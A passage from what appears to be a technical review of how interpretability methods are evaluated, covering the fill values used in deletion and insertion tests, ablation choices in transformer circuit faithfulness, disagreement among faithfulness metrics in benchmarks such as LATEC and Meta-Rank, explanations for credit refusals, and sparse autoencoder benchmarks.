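Gradient-Input wins with the zero fill and Saliency wins with the noise, although the model and both explanations stay the same. Setting x₁ to zero removes its whole contribution of 4, while setting x₂ to zero removes only 3. Adding 0.5 to x₁ lowers the output by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to x₂ lowers it by 1.5. The zero fill therefore rewards methods that rank inputs by how much each contributed, and the noise rewards methods that rank them by how sensitive the output is to each, though people call both kinds of input "important".

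Replacing inputs with a constant can also reverse the ranking, without any noise. Replacing x₁ with a constant c lowers the output by 4 + c, and replacing x₂ with c lowers it by 3 + 3c. Gradient-Input therefore has the better order if c is below 0.5, Saliency does if c is above 0.5, and they tie at 0.5.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) states two general results for linear models. When removed inputs are set to zero, Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion get the best possible deletion score, because in a linear model all four rank the inputs by weight times value. When uniform noise is added to the inputs instead, the best methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. A corollary extends both results to insertion.

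The second result needs a restriction that the paper leaves out. The proof sorts the inputs by signed weight, largest first, but adding positive noise to an input with a positive weight raises the output, so this order gives the worst deletion score. The result holds when every weight is negative, as in the example above, and Saliency means the size of the gradient. If the noise averaged zero, the expected output of a linear model would never change and every method would tie. The example still proves the main point, that the best method depends on the fill.

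### Eleven fills on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues also tested whether this happens in real networks. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the comparison with different fills. The insertion comparison used 14,000 explanations and 11 fills: zero, a random colour, uniform noise, normally distributed noise, the dataset's average colour, the image's average colour, the dataset's median colour, pixels shuffled across the whole image, pixels shuffled within a small area, and two fills that scramble the image's spatial frequencies, one changing their strength and the other their phase.

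The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed greatly from one fill to another, while the ranking by insertion score changed much less. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the deletion ranking was again unstable, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable than on the ResNet50. The paper charts the ranks but doesn't report a statistic such as Kendall's tau, so it is hard to say exactly how much less stable the deletion rankings were. Each method was scored on over 2,000 images, so the large changes in rank are unlikely to be due to chance.

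Picard and colleagues argue that insertion is stable for a bad reason, which weakens the case for preferring it to deletion. At each step of both tests, they used the network's internal representations to measure how far the partly filled image was from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any the network had been trained on, while 80% of the deletion score came from images fairly similar to the training images.

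This follows from where each test starts. Deletion starts with the real photograph, and a good map makes the network's output drop within a few steps, while most of the photograph is still there. Insertion starts with only fill, and the method that gives the network a recognisable image soonest wins. That task is much the same whatever the fill, so insertion rankings may agree with each other because they share a fault.

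*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason and adds that a spread-out map scores better on insertion because it restores more of the secondary evidence early. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does best on insertion while its own method, HSIC, does best on deletion. In a linear model the two scores would always agree on the best method, because removing a set of pixels would lower the output by as much as inserting them would raise it. The scores can only disagree about RISE and HSIC because real networks respond to combinations of pixels.

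### Looking for a neutral fill

Picard and colleagues suggest judging a fill by whether it removes the information in the pixels and whether the resulting images still resemble the network's normal inputs. None of the existing fills they tested did well on both. Fills that removed more information also produced stranger images. With many fills, the ResNet50 often predicted a class with high confidence even when the image contained nothing but fill.

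One might instead fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, but the model may restore what the researcher wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map would mark the snow, and the deletion test would remove it. The generative model would then fill the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture. The classifier's confidence would stay high, so the correct map would get a bad score.

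They propose making a separate fill image for each network. They adjust an image until the activity feeding the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for natural images. The last layer's output then depends almost entirely on its biases. This fill gave a better trade-off between removal and realism than the existing ones. It is promising, but the experiments don't compare the resulting ranking of methods with any outside criterion. Scores are also harder to compare across networks because each network has a different fill.

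However, the same fill can affect two networks differently, which is a good reason to make the fill depend on the network. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two copies of ResNet50 that were trained differently. Patches of average colour badly disrupted the standard copy. The other copy, which had seen heavily altered images in training, stayed confident in the right class even when such patches covered much of the picture.

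Blücher and colleagues had earlier proposed keeping whatever fill is convenient and changing the score. They built 40 versions of the test from five fills, four patch sizes and the two copies of ResNet50, and used each version to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. They ran each version twice, first removing the most important patches first, which is deletion, and then removing the least important first. With the same fill, the second run produces the same images as insertion, but in reverse order, so it amounts to an insertion score. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings for deletion and 23 for the reverse test.

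The paper illustrates the problem with three of the methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the network one layer at a time.

| Test | Fill taken from other training images | Fill painted by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 1. Integrated Gradients, 2. LRP, 3. Saliency | 1. LRP, 2. Saliency, 3. Integrated Gradients |
| Least important first | 1. LRP, 2. Saliency, 3. Integrated Gradients | 1. Integrated Gradients, 2. LRP, 3. Saliency |

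Changing what replaces the removed part moves Integrated Gradients from first to last in one test and from last to first in the other. In both tests, Kendall's tau between the rankings under the two replacements is −0.33.

Blücher and colleagues explain this using the curve for a random order of removal. If the fill is very disruptive, even random removal makes the output collapse, so a good map can't do much better than chance on deletion. If the fill is gentle, the output stays high under random removal, and the insertion score differs little between good and bad maps. They therefore subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). A random order scores zero on average and the best possible score is 1, whatever the fill. SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining changes were between methods next to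 each other in the ranking or among the low-ranked methods.

Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods and found it as unstable as the scores it combines. They suggest that the earlier study by Blücher and colleagues lacked fills that remove a lot of information. This is debatable, because that study included patches from other training images, which made confidence in the original class fall steeply. Blücher and colleagues measure removal by the network's confidence in the original class, while Picard and colleagues measure it by the overall strength of the network's outputs, which a patch showing another object could keep high. Picard and colleagues also ranked twice as many methods, which gives the order more ways to change.

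If Picard and colleagues are right about insertion, SRG has another weakness, because half of its score would come mostly from unnatural images. In SRG's favour, Blücher and colleagues found that its ranking agreed with the deletion ranking they trusted most, which used the diffusion model, but the husky example is an objection to that kind of fill. SRG is a reasonable way to reduce the influence of the fill, and its agreement across 40 versions is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle which ranking is right.

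Researchers still use insertion minus deletion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports it as "faithfulness", and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the two curves, then uses the difference between them as its faithfulness metric. The second paper acknowledges that the scores are sensitive to their settings, and also tests its best methods on a metric based on the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Optimising for a metric makes the fill matter more. Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values, an attribution method, scored 0.47 on SRG when computed with the same fill as the test and 0.40 when computed with the average colour. They also point out that someone could promote almost any method by choosing the right version of the test. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates such manipulation on several datasets and models, through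 seemingly harmless changes in settings.

### The same choice inside a language model

The fill value also matters in research on the internal workings of language models. Many researchers in this field look for circuits, small sets of a model's components and connections that are supposed to carry out a particular task. To test a circuit, they ablate the rest of the model, replacing the activity there with something else. If the model still does the task, the circuit gets a high faithfulness score.

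Removing a model component also requires a replacement for its activity. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activity over many inputs, and resample ablation, also called counterfactual ablation, uses its activity on a different prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name Mary. The score compares how strongly the circuit prefers the right name with how strongly the full model does:

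faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's score for Mary − its score for John) / (full model's score for Mary − its score for John)

The researchers who found the circuit reported 87%, using mean ablation on whole components and taking account of which word positions the circuit was supposed to use. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, while ablating at every word position gave lower ones. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Scores across the combinations ranged from below 0%, where the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability, to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis about the circuit had a median well above 100%.

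The averaging method also affected the score. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Adding up each one's preferences and then dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/5, or 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study added first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

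Another example from Miller and colleagues, in which a model has to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball, shows why the fill has such an effect. When they applied mean ablation to the whole model, it got about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing. When they resampled the whole model, it got none right, because the replacement activity always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Resampling is a harder test for a circuit to pass because it adds evidence for a wrong answer, whereas mean ablation only removes the evidence for the right one.

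These experiments score one circuit at a time, so they don't show that two rival circuits for the same task would swap ranks. Miller and colleagues did compare three automatic circuit-search methods, using two tiny transformers compiled directly from short programs so that the true circuit was known. An earlier study had found that none of the three methods fully recovered the true circuit, but it had defined that circuit by zero ablation, while the methods searched using resampling or an approximation of it. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly and so tied.

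One connection explains much of the mismatch. It carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection looks necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. So even a known ground truth can depend on the fill. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the sentence about Mary, they would use zero ablation to find everything involved, including the components that make the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation to find only the components that select which name.

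### Agreeing on one ablation

Researchers can make their results comparable by all using the same ablation. In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) score every circuit with counterfactual ablation on fixed pairs of prompts. They prefer this method because it always replaces the removed activity with activity the model would really produce.

This choice favours methods that use the same ablation when searching for a circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. On the benchmark's main measure of closeness to the full model, EAP with counterfactual ablation beat EAP with mean ablation on all 11 combinations of model and task. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this, partly because the search then resembles the test. On a model they trained to contain a known circuit, mean ablation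 did better. The chance that a connection in the true circuit ranked above one outside it was 0.78 with mean ablation and 0.73 with counterfactual ablation. A gap of 0.05 on one model is weak evidence, but this is the benchmark's only comparison of the two where the true circuit is known.

Researchers who use the same ablation must also choose what counts as a good score. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they defined a metric for each. Both metrics rescale the formula above so that the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1, and both combine results for circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so a circuit scores higher when its output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the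 curve and 1, so any deviation from the full model counts against the circuit.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B on simple multiple-choice questions. The NAP methods score individual neurons instead of connections, and "IG" marks versions that average gradients over several steps. IFR measures similarity between connected parts without intervening on them.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | Rank | CPR (higher is better) | Rank |
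|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.09 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.13 | 2 | 0.79 | 5 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.14 | 3 | 1.05 | 3 |
| EAP, mean | 0.16 | 4 | 0.13 | 7 |
| NAP | 0.32 | 5 | 1.69 | 2 |
| NAP-IG | 0.33 | 6 | 1.87 | 1 |
| IFR | 0.48 | 7 | 0.52 | 6 |

Kendall's tau between the CPR and CMD rankings is −0.14. NAP-IG comes first on CPR and second to last on CMD. The disagreement is unusually strong, and the public test set for this task has only 50 questions. On the task of choosing between names, with the same Llama model, both metrics rank NAP-IG, NAP and IFR last, in the same order. Across the benchmark, EAP-IG-inputs generally does best on both metrics.

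The scores in the two columns also come from different circuits. Mueller and colleagues built each CPR circuit from the components with the most positive estimated effects, and each CMD circuit from those with the largest effects in either direction. The reversal therefore reflects both the formula and how each method's estimates are turned into a circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, suggests choosing by purpose: CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including unwanted behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding components with a strong negative effect. The method will include them in a small circuit, and they will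 lower the circuit's performance below the full model's. The paper reports CMD only in its appendix.

Other recent studies also use a single type of ablation throughout. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation for every circuit it tests. So does *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025). They trained small models in which most of the weights were zero, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple programming tasks to a set standard. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. When they instead ablated only the circuit and left everything else intact, performance fell sharply. The 16-fold difference still depends on mean ablation, because what replaces the removed parts affects how much of a model a circuit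 needs to include.

Repeating an experiment with a second type of ablation is a simple way to check whether the choice matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which relies on zero ablation, calls zero an arbitrary value and reruns its main experiments with averages. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain components returned the model to ordinary addition. Its accuracy fell to 0% on the altered task and rose to 100% on normal sums. Zero ablation, mean ablation and the paper's own method all gave this result, so some findings do not depend on what replaces the removed part.

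The model's structure can also give a reason to prefer one fill. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, argue that zero is a poor choice for neurons but a sensible one for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Those features are active only when they shift the model's activity away from its average, so setting one to zero means it has nothing to add. But a justified fill doesn't guarantee a good score. Their two circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48, where 1 would be a perfect match, and they say they had not captured the full mechanism.

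A more demanding check is whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested this on the task of choosing between names. Under mean ablation, the circuit researchers had found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. It matched the model well only where the model was right, which is a serious gap if the purpose is to understand failures. This check also involves ablation, and its results varied with the type used.

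Gao and colleagues tested a circuit without any fill. The circuit decides whether to close a nested list in a program by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If that account is right, a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They gave longer lists to the complete model, with nothing ablated, and it made the predicted mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for that circuit, but interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and a successful prediction doesn't provide a score for ranking methods.

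## Many tests of one property: faithfulness metrics that disagree

Deletion and insertion scores are two of many faithfulness metrics. If these metrics all measured the same property, they should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett and colleagues checked this in 2020 by correlating the scores of several metrics. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) reports that the scores in that study depended heavily on details such as the fill value and whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics seemed to measure different properties. Gevaert and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more metrics, and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily carry over to another.

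### Twenty metrics and seventeen methods

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison, the LATEC benchmark, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They ran 17 attribution methods on nine datasets of images, three-dimensional medical data and point clouds, with three types of model for each dataset, and scored the results with 20 metrics. That makes 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether an explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly), and three measure complexity (whether the explanation is concise).

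To test whether the metrics in a group agree, Klein and colleagues compared the ranks that those metrics gave each attribution method. The ranks lie close together if the metrics agree, and scatter like random draws if the metrics have nothing in common. For 17 methods, random ranks have a standard deviation of 4.9. Klein and colleagues used Levene's test to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than that, repeated the test for every dataset and model, and counted how often the metrics passed. At the 10% significance level they used, random ranks should pass about one time in ten.

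On images, the metrics passed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. All three methods approximate Shapley values, which divide a model's output among the parts of the input by averaging each part's effect over many combinations of the others. The metrics passed in about 27% of cases for Occlusion, InputXGradient, ScoreCAM (a relative of GradCAM) and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input). These figures average all three groups of metrics. The faithfulness metrics alone never passed for Occlusion. A test on eleven ranks or fewer can easily miss moderate agreement, so a failed test does not prove that the ranks are random.

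The next table summarises how four of the methods ranked on images under the eleven faithfulness metrics. The ranks are calculated from LATEC's results. LRP Attention applies layer-wise relevance propagation to a transformer's attention layers.

| Method | Best rank | Worst rank | Mean rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 1 | 12 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| LRP Attention | 1 | 17 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
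| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8 | 17 | 14.3 | 2.7 |

LRP Attention came first on three metrics and last on another, so a researcher who used only one of these metrics could have reported it as either the best method or the worst.

Nearly all of the metrics agree in ranking Kernel SHAP close to the bottom, but this may reflect its settings more than the method itself. Klein and colleagues divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and estimated each Kernel SHAP map from 10 altered copies of the image. A standard ImageNet image has roughly 200 such patches, and 10 samples are far too few to estimate 200 values well.

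Metrics can also agree because they share a flaw. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them. The metrics gave high complexity scores to maps from GradCAM and related methods, although those maps look tidier than most. All three metrics treat each pixel separately and don't account for whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

### Why the ranks scatter

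Klein and colleagues found that disagreement depended on the attribution method, particularly how closely it resembled the metric, and barely on the dataset or type of model. The region perturbation metric alters whole patches of the image, as Occlusion does, and it ranked Occlusion third. Insertion, deletion and pixel flipping, which change the image in much finer steps, ranked it 12th, 15th and 16th. Occlusion scores whole regions rather than single pixels, so it provides little of the fine detail these metrics use. Circuit-search methods had a similar advantage when the test used the same ablation as the search.

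Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping tend to give similar rankings because they are variants of one procedure. A study that used only those three would find agreement, mostly because it had run nearly the same test three times. ROAD also removes the most important pixels, but it fills the gaps with noisy interpolated values so that the image stays closer to the model's usual inputs. Its rankings were negatively correlated with those of the pixel metrics whose weakness it was designed to correct.

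Some of the disagreement is probably error. One LATEC metric checks whether images with similar saliency maps get the same label. It ranked layer-wise relevance propagation first, while the other ten faithfulness metrics ranked it between 11th and 16th. The metric needs several images with the same label, but Klein and colleagues note that a sample of 50 or 100 ImageNet images will almost never contain enough, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

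Their remedy is to use many metrics and show how much the metrics disagree. For each metric, they take the median score on every combination of dataset and model, average those medians, and rank the methods. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's rank across the metrics. Expected Gradients does best overall on faithfulness and robustness under this scheme, though no method ranks high on everything.

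Reporting the spread is a clear improvement, because it separates a method that every metric places in the middle from one like LRP Attention, whose rank varies between metrics. But averaging ranks has other problems. It weights every metric equally here, so three versions of the pixel test count three times, as does any fault they share.

### Changing the model, the images and the order of removal

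Duan, Li and colleagues kept the test the same and varied the conditions in which they ran it. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, they present Meta-Rank, a benchmark that removes pixels and records how far the model's accuracy falls. It covers eight attribution methods, six network architectures, four datasets and two orders of removal, with either the most important or the least important pixels removed first. They did not pair every network with every dataset, so there are 26 test cases.

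Duan and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings for three of the networks and three of the datasets and called any correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changes between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

The threshold is strict for eight methods. If one method fell four places and the rest kept their order, the correlation would drop to 0.76. Some of the rankings that missed the threshold may therefore still be fairly similar.

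The rankings were much steadier when only the stage of training changed. Duan and colleagues saved one network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through its training images, and the ranking after 200 passes differed only slightly from those after 100 and 150. If random error dominated the test, it would probably have reshuffled the methods here too. Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD on four of the test cases. ROAD was designed to make the two orders of removal agree, but none of the correlations was strong.

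LATEC seems to contradict this, since Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly held across datasets and model types. This is probably because they averaged over many metrics before comparing, which reduces the variation that Duan and colleagues saw in a single test.

The two benchmarks still disagree after averaging. Duan and colleagues combine Meta-Rank's 26 rankings into a leaderboard, based on how often each method beats each of the others. Six of these methods also appear in LATEC, which reports separate results for convolutional networks, the only kind of network that Meta-Rank covers.

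| Method | Order in Meta-Rank | Order in LATEC (faithfulness, images) |
|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency | 4 | 5 (tied) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5 | 5 (tied) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 6 | 3 |

Kendall's tau between the two orders is only 0.27. Both rankings were averaged over many settings to make them dependable, but they still differ on which of these methods is best.

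### Testing the metrics on damaged explanations

Neither benchmark has an outside criterion to show which metrics to believe. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, created one by damaging explanations on purpose. They also proposed a new metric. An explanation that describes how a model uses its features should, they argue, be enough to rebuild the model's predictions. They worked with tables of measurements and turned each explanation into one curve per feature, showing how much each value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction. They then added the curves up:

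g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

Here c_j is the curve for feature j, and a is a constant that sets the overall level. The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that g reproduces on new data.

On 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.80, accumulated local effects (ALE) 0.71, partial dependence plots 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to fit, LIME rose to 0.76 and SHAP only to 0.82, so LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale. The ranking also depended on the data, with partial dependence plots narrowly beating SHAP on each of five artificial datasets with independent features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that no sum of single-feature curves can do better than partial dependence when features are independent.

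To test the metrics, they damaged the curves by adding increasing amounts of noise or by shuffling each curve's values, which attaches the effects to the wrong feature values. A sound metric should score the intact explanation above the damaged one. The table shows how often each metric did so, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Metric | Mild noise | Shuffled | Average over all four kinds of damage |
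|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Rebuilt predictions (R²) | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged explanation the better score about two times in three. They measure how concentrated an explanation is, and noise tends to inflate a few features at random. They aren't meant to measure faithfulness, but readers may treat a better score as a better explanation when a benchmark lists them beside faithfulness metrics. Infidelity is meant to measure faithfulness, so its failure on shuffled curves is more serious.

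Passing the test is weaker evidence about a metric than failing it. Max-sensitivity measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, yet it did nearly as well as the best metric, presumably because damaged curves are jagged. It would not detect a smooth explanation that was completely wrong. Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge that damaging curves may favor a metric built from curves, such as their own.

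Even the metrics that pass can disagree with each other. Faithfulness correlation and the rebuilt-prediction score both did very well on damaged explanations, but their rankings of the four intact methods on the same model and data had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.45.

### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreement to explanations whose claims are unspecified, and they illustrate it with three established metrics. Let s(x) be the model's score for the answer it gave, φ the list of attribution values, and I a change to the input.

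infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(input with only the marked parts kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(input with the marked parts removed)

In the first formula, φ·I is the sum of each attribution value times the change in that feature. This sum is the drop in the score that the explanation predicts, and infidelity compares it with the actual drop. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are the keep-only and deletion tests, but they measure the size of the drop instead of whether the answer changes. (LATEC also has a metric called sufficiency, but it is a different test, based on similar saliency maps.) Low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good.

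Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treat the two features with the highest values as the marked parts.

| Explanation | Marked features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
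|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins on one metric. Infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three in exactly opposite orders, so Kendall's tau between them is −1. Explanation A is best on infidelity because it gives the exact effect of removing any single feature. But it ranks features 1 and 2 highest, and those two alone produce a score of only 1, so A is worst on sufficiency. C is best on comprehensiveness for the same reason, since removing its top features, 3 and 4, leaves only 1 and 2. The metrics disagree even though the example contains no noise or mistakes.

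According to Shanklin and colleagues, a faithfulness metric of this kind makes three choices:

- **Which comparisons.** The metric has to specify the altered inputs on which it runs the model. Sufficiency uses one, with everything outside the marked parts removed, while infidelity uses many random changes.
- **How to assess each one.** Comprehensiveness rewards a large drop in the score. Infidelity rewards a drop of the size that the explanation predicted, whether large or small.
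- **How to aggregate them.** Infidelity takes an average. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the drops with the sums of their attribution values, so doubling every value leaves its score unchanged and can ruin the infidelity score.

They rewrite eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The scheme covers only metrics that query a fixed model, not those that retrain it.

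This account may also explain part of infidelity's poor result on the shuffled curves. Selbæk and Hammer used small random changes to the input, and with small changes infidelity rewards values that behave like slopes, which measure how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes. Their curves give contributions instead. If a model's output is 2x and x is 3, the slope is 2, but the contribution compared with x = 0 is 6. Infidelity would penalize the 6 even though it is the correct contribution.

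### Reasons for refusing credit

If what an explanation claims depends on how it is used, specifying the use should narrow the choice of metric. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices US lenders send to explain why they refused credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's own, in every possible order, and averages how much each switch raises the risk score. These averages are Shapley values, and the notice lists the factors with the largest ones. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ranking possible notices by a version of faithfulness correlation,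 so they can ask what would justify each choice in that metric's definition.

The reference applicant acts as a fill value. The bank's researchers allow several references, but their illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an applicant who only just qualifies. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show people where they fell short. The official interpretation of the regulation accepts a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but it also accepts a comparison with all applicants. The purpose of the notice therefore supports using a borderline applicant more firmly than the legal text does.

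It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If that figure was wrong in the applicant's file, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

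One could instead rank each factor by the effect of changing it alone, but this fails in a different case. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty. Neither would then count as a reason, although together they caused the penalty. The regulation requires the reasons to be accurate and complete, but it prescribes no single method for selecting them and doesn't require the lender to explain how each factor counted. Shanklin and colleagues leave open both the choice of method and the justification for the assessment and aggregation steps.

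### Whether disagreement makes the metrics unreliable

Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote two groups of them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found some of these metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal", at least for networks that process graphs.

Disagreement alone does not justify this pessimism. In the example with four features, all three metrics are calculated perfectly and still rank the explanations differently. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had stronger evidence. By Selbæk and Hammer's account, the study found that several widely used metrics failed to recover the known correct scores on transparent models. A metric that fails this way is unsuitable whatever the explanation is for, and so is one that needs repeated labels and gets almost none. It makes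 sense to test a metric against known answers first and, if it passes, to ask whether it suits the intended use.

Even then, purpose will not settle every disagreement between metrics. Deletion and ROAD both test whether the model relied on the pixels that a map ranks highest, and they differ mainly in what replaces those pixels. A doctor or an auditor who wants to know what the model relied on has no obvious reason to prefer one replacement to the other, yet the two metrics' rankings were negatively correlated in LATEC. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a choice like this can be either part of what a metric claims to measure or a source of error, depending on the setting. Their approach also requires a particular use, but LATEC and Meta-Rank rank attribution methods for general use, so they offer no such grounds for trusting one valid metric over another.

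## Sparse autoencoders: when the benchmark cannot separate the contestants

LATEC and Meta-Rank compare attribution methods that work quite differently. Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often compare versions that differ in one detail of training, so they need metrics that detect much smaller differences.

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything to a human reader, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE is a small network that tries to undo this. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of latents z, most of which are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

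z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE learns the weights W and offsets b, and σ sets low values to zero. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active latents (L0) small. Ideally, each latent responds to one recognisable concept, such as French text, and the decoder contains the direction in which the model represents that concept.

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model represents to check an SAE against. Researchers have mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuild the model's activations at a given L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory rebuild the activations perfectly with one active latent at a time and still explain nothing about the model.

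### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench therefore adds metrics based on what people want to do with an SAE. Six of them matter here:

- Sparse probing picks the k latents that best distinguish texts with some property, such as being in French, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those latents alone. The score is the probe's accuracy, averaged over tasks from five datasets.
- Sae-probes, which SAEBench's developers added after publication, does the same with 113 datasets and tunes each probe more carefully.
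- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the probe can use gender as a shortcut. It then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and checks how well the probe identifies professions when gender no longer gives them away.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several professions or product types. It sets the N latents that matter most to one probe to zero, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others.
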